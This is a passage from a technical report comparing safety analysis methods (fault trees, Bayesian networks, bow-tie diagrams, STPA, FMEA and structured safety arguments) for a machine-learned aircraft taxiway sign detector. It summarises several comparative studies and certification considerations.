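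*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* argues that restricting causes to a tree "drastically limits modeling possibilities", and tests causal Bayesian networks on a perception system for automated driving. The criticism is fair for causes that vary by degree, although an analyst could reproduce the small example above with three branches in a tree. But five conditions at three levels each would give 243 combinations. A Bayesian network has the same problem if all five conditions affect the detector directly, because the detector's table also has 243 rows, which someone must fill from data, judgement or a simplifying formula.

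Like fault trees, ordinary Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, so to model a crew that relies more on the alert after each quiet month, the analyst has to draw a separate copy of the variables for each month. If nobody includes fuel trucks as a variable, the calculation leaves them out, as a fault tree would.

### Consequences and barriers

A *bow-tie diagram* puts the top event in the middle, with its possible causes, called threats, on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent the event, and those on the right are meant to prevent or reduce the harm that follows. The diagram also shows *escalation factors*, which weaken barriers.

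For the braking system, the event in the middle could be "the aircraft passes the No Entry sign":

| Part of the bow-tie | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | The crew takes a wrong turn |
| Barriers before the event | The crew's lookout; the No Entry alert |
| Escalation factor | Low sun weakens both barriers |
| Barriers after the event | A controller tells the crew to stop; the crew of an oncoming aircraft brakes |
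| Consequence | Two aircraft collide on a one-way taxiway |

In a bow-tie diagram, the missed sign is a failed barrier. That makes the diagram useful to an airport, which can't retrain the network but can improve the controllers' view of the taxiway. It is much less useful for finding out why the network missed the sign.

SafeTeam Consortium's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025) describes a two-day workshop at the UK Civil Aviation Authority in September 2024, where 21 members of a European research project tried bow-tie analysis on AI tools for aviation. They found it helpful for conventional hazards but too linear for learning systems and for interactions between people and machines. They concluded that bow-ties are not appropriate for higher levels of automation. This is not the authority's formal position, and its experts have not reviewed the report's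 recommendations.

The conclusion seems too broad for a frozen detector that only alerts a pilot. It is also in some tension with another part of the report, which suggests using fault trees to trace false readings to system design, data quality or human-machine interaction. The left side of a bow-tie is roughly a simplified fault tree, so the objection that bow-ties are too linear also applies to fault trees.

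### What comparative studies found

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 21 students, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. The students worked in three groups of seven to list safety requirements for the software in train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used a different method on each system: fault trees, STPA, or *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), which starts from the ways each part can fail and works out the effects.

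| Method | Average share of the requirements listed | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA took longest but produced more requirements per minute than the other two. The first measure, which the paper calls "recall", is each method's share of everything the students wrote down, since the three figures add up to 100 per cent. Nobody compared the lists with the requirements that the systems needed. The scheme for sorting requirements into types also came partly from Leveson's own work, which may have favoured STPA. A fault tree follows one unwanted event in depth, so a short list of requirements does not necessarily mean that the students used it badly.

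Aviation comparisons mostly favour STPA as well. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015), in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, compared it with the standard aircraft safety assessment, which includes fault trees, using the wheel-brake example from ARP 4761. The 2014 report on this work, as quoted in the mailing-list thread *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, concluded that STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, especially in software, human factors and operations. In the same thread, Ladkin (2014) accepted redoing a worked example as a normal way to compare methods and agreed that the traditional ones need improvement, but warned against generalising too far from the result.

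Later comparisons used real systems. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, summarise many of them in a report for the FAA:

| System | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner engine control | Rolls-Royce applied STPA after the standard process and two years of flight tests | STPA found a potentially catastrophic common-mode failure and 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour |
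| Drone that detects and avoids traffic | Separate expert teams used STPA and functional hazard assessment | The hazard assessment did not cover five of nine types of unsafe coordination |
| Cooling system with automation and human operators | Independent expert teams used fault trees, FMEA and STPA | Only STPA found the design flaws behind real accidents |

The cooling-system study is the strongest evidence against relying on fault trees alone, because the researchers could check the teams' analyses against accidents the teams did not know about. But Thomas, who ran the study, also co-wrote the standard handbook on STPA. The summaries don't report how many STPA scenarios turned out to be unimportant, or whether the other teams found anything the STPA team missed.

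About 20 experts from aviation authorities and NASA also tried STPA for the same report and found flaws in real systems that earlier teams had overlooked. Most believed STPA would catch the problems of the 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. But they already knew what those problems were, and Boeing had not drawn a fault tree for the MCAS event, so the accident is little evidence of how well a fault tree would have done.

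None of these aviation comparisons tests the methods on a learned component. Qi and colleagues used one in a case study of autonomous emergency braking, but they compared their own DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA, not with a fault tree. It is therefore still only a reasonable guess that STPA would find more causes of a missed No Entry sign than a fault tree would. STPA would probably do better on the missing feedback to the crew than on the fuel trucks.

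### Safety arguments

A structured safety argument has a different job. It starts with a claim, such as "this component is acceptably safe", and divides it into premises that each need evidence. Paul and colleagues build such arguments for their runway alignment system from three *overarching properties*, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative route to approval for software that existing standards do not suit:

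| Property | What the developer must show | For the sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The specified behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what is wanted | The requirements include an alert at least 66 metres from the sign |
| Correctness | The product behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions | Tests of whole approaches meet the limit on missed signs |
| Innocuity | Anything in the product that the specification does not require has no unacceptable impact | No unintended behaviour of the network creates an unacceptable risk |

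Innocuity is hard to show for a neural network because nobody can identify which parts of it are not required. Paul and colleagues instead require developers to identify every failure condition of the component and mitigate each one, either in the component or further along the chain.

A fault tree can supply evidence for these premises. Its cut sets show which combinations of events defeat a mitigation, and the analyst can use its numbers to check whether the total meets the safety objective. The argument does not find the causes, so if the analyst has left low sun out of the tree, the argument can omit it too and still look complete. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove a list of failure conditions complete. They don't prescribe how to support a premise, and they leave open how to give a learned model a failure probability like a sensor's.

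Writing the argument can still expose weak evidence. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) applies the overarching properties to a learned system that identifies which lights or other devices technicians have connected to an aircraft's computers. Its hazard assessment found that mistaking another device for a light could cause a fire. Writing the argument revealed several *defeaters*, or reasons to doubt a claim, in the machine-learning technology. An analyst can use the fault tree to look for the fault behind such a doubt.

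### Why keep the tree, and what to add to it

One practical advantage of the fault tree is that regulators know how to review it. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the FAA has no guidance for applicants who want to base a submission on STPA, and that its staff lack experience using STPA to meet regulatory objectives. STPA teams also need a facilitator, typically with years of practice. These are poor reasons to think that the fault tree finds more causes, but a manufacturer that needs a certificate has to consider them.

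The tree also produces numbers that engineers can use to divide the safety objective among teams. STPA can show that a late alert is dangerous, but not what share of the objective the camera team must meet. A Bayesian network can also calculate probabilities and handles dependent causes better, but single points of failure are easier to see in a tree's list of cut sets.

Minimal cut sets can also help analysts explain an incident after it happens. In *Actual causality in fault trees*, Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) use a formal theory of what it means for one event to have caused another, and show how minimal cut sets give rise to such causes.

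Practitioners often combine methods. Thomas and Van Houdt describe how Bell used STPA alongside the standard civil and military processes for a future rotorcraft with advanced autonomy. The team had planned to add the STPA results to its existing analyses, but some of the complex behaviours did not fit the format of a functional hazard assessment. Analysts who combine methods may therefore need to keep separate records of findings that cannot be written as events in a fault tree.

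*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, cites work that combines STPA with fault trees for mobile robots, with FMEA for road vehicles, and with Bayesian networks for missions shared by people and machines. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) combines bow-ties with structured arguments in one software tool. Each barrier in its bow-ties can have its own diagram, so the No Entry alert could be one barrier in an airport's diagram and a full system in the manufacturer's.

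For the braking system, it would make sense to use STPA early, while it is still easy to add a message about poor visibility, and then use recorded approaches to search for triggering conditions. The fault tree could include the causes that fit, and a small Bayesian network could calculate how glare affects the detector and the crew.

*From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025) reports, from interviews with ten experts, that aircraft manufacturing and flight operations rely on certification and compliance, while air traffic management relies more on assessing risks under uncertainty. An air traffic control organisation analysing a tool that advises controllers could therefore start with STPA or a bow-tie, and use a fault tree for the parts whose failures it can count.
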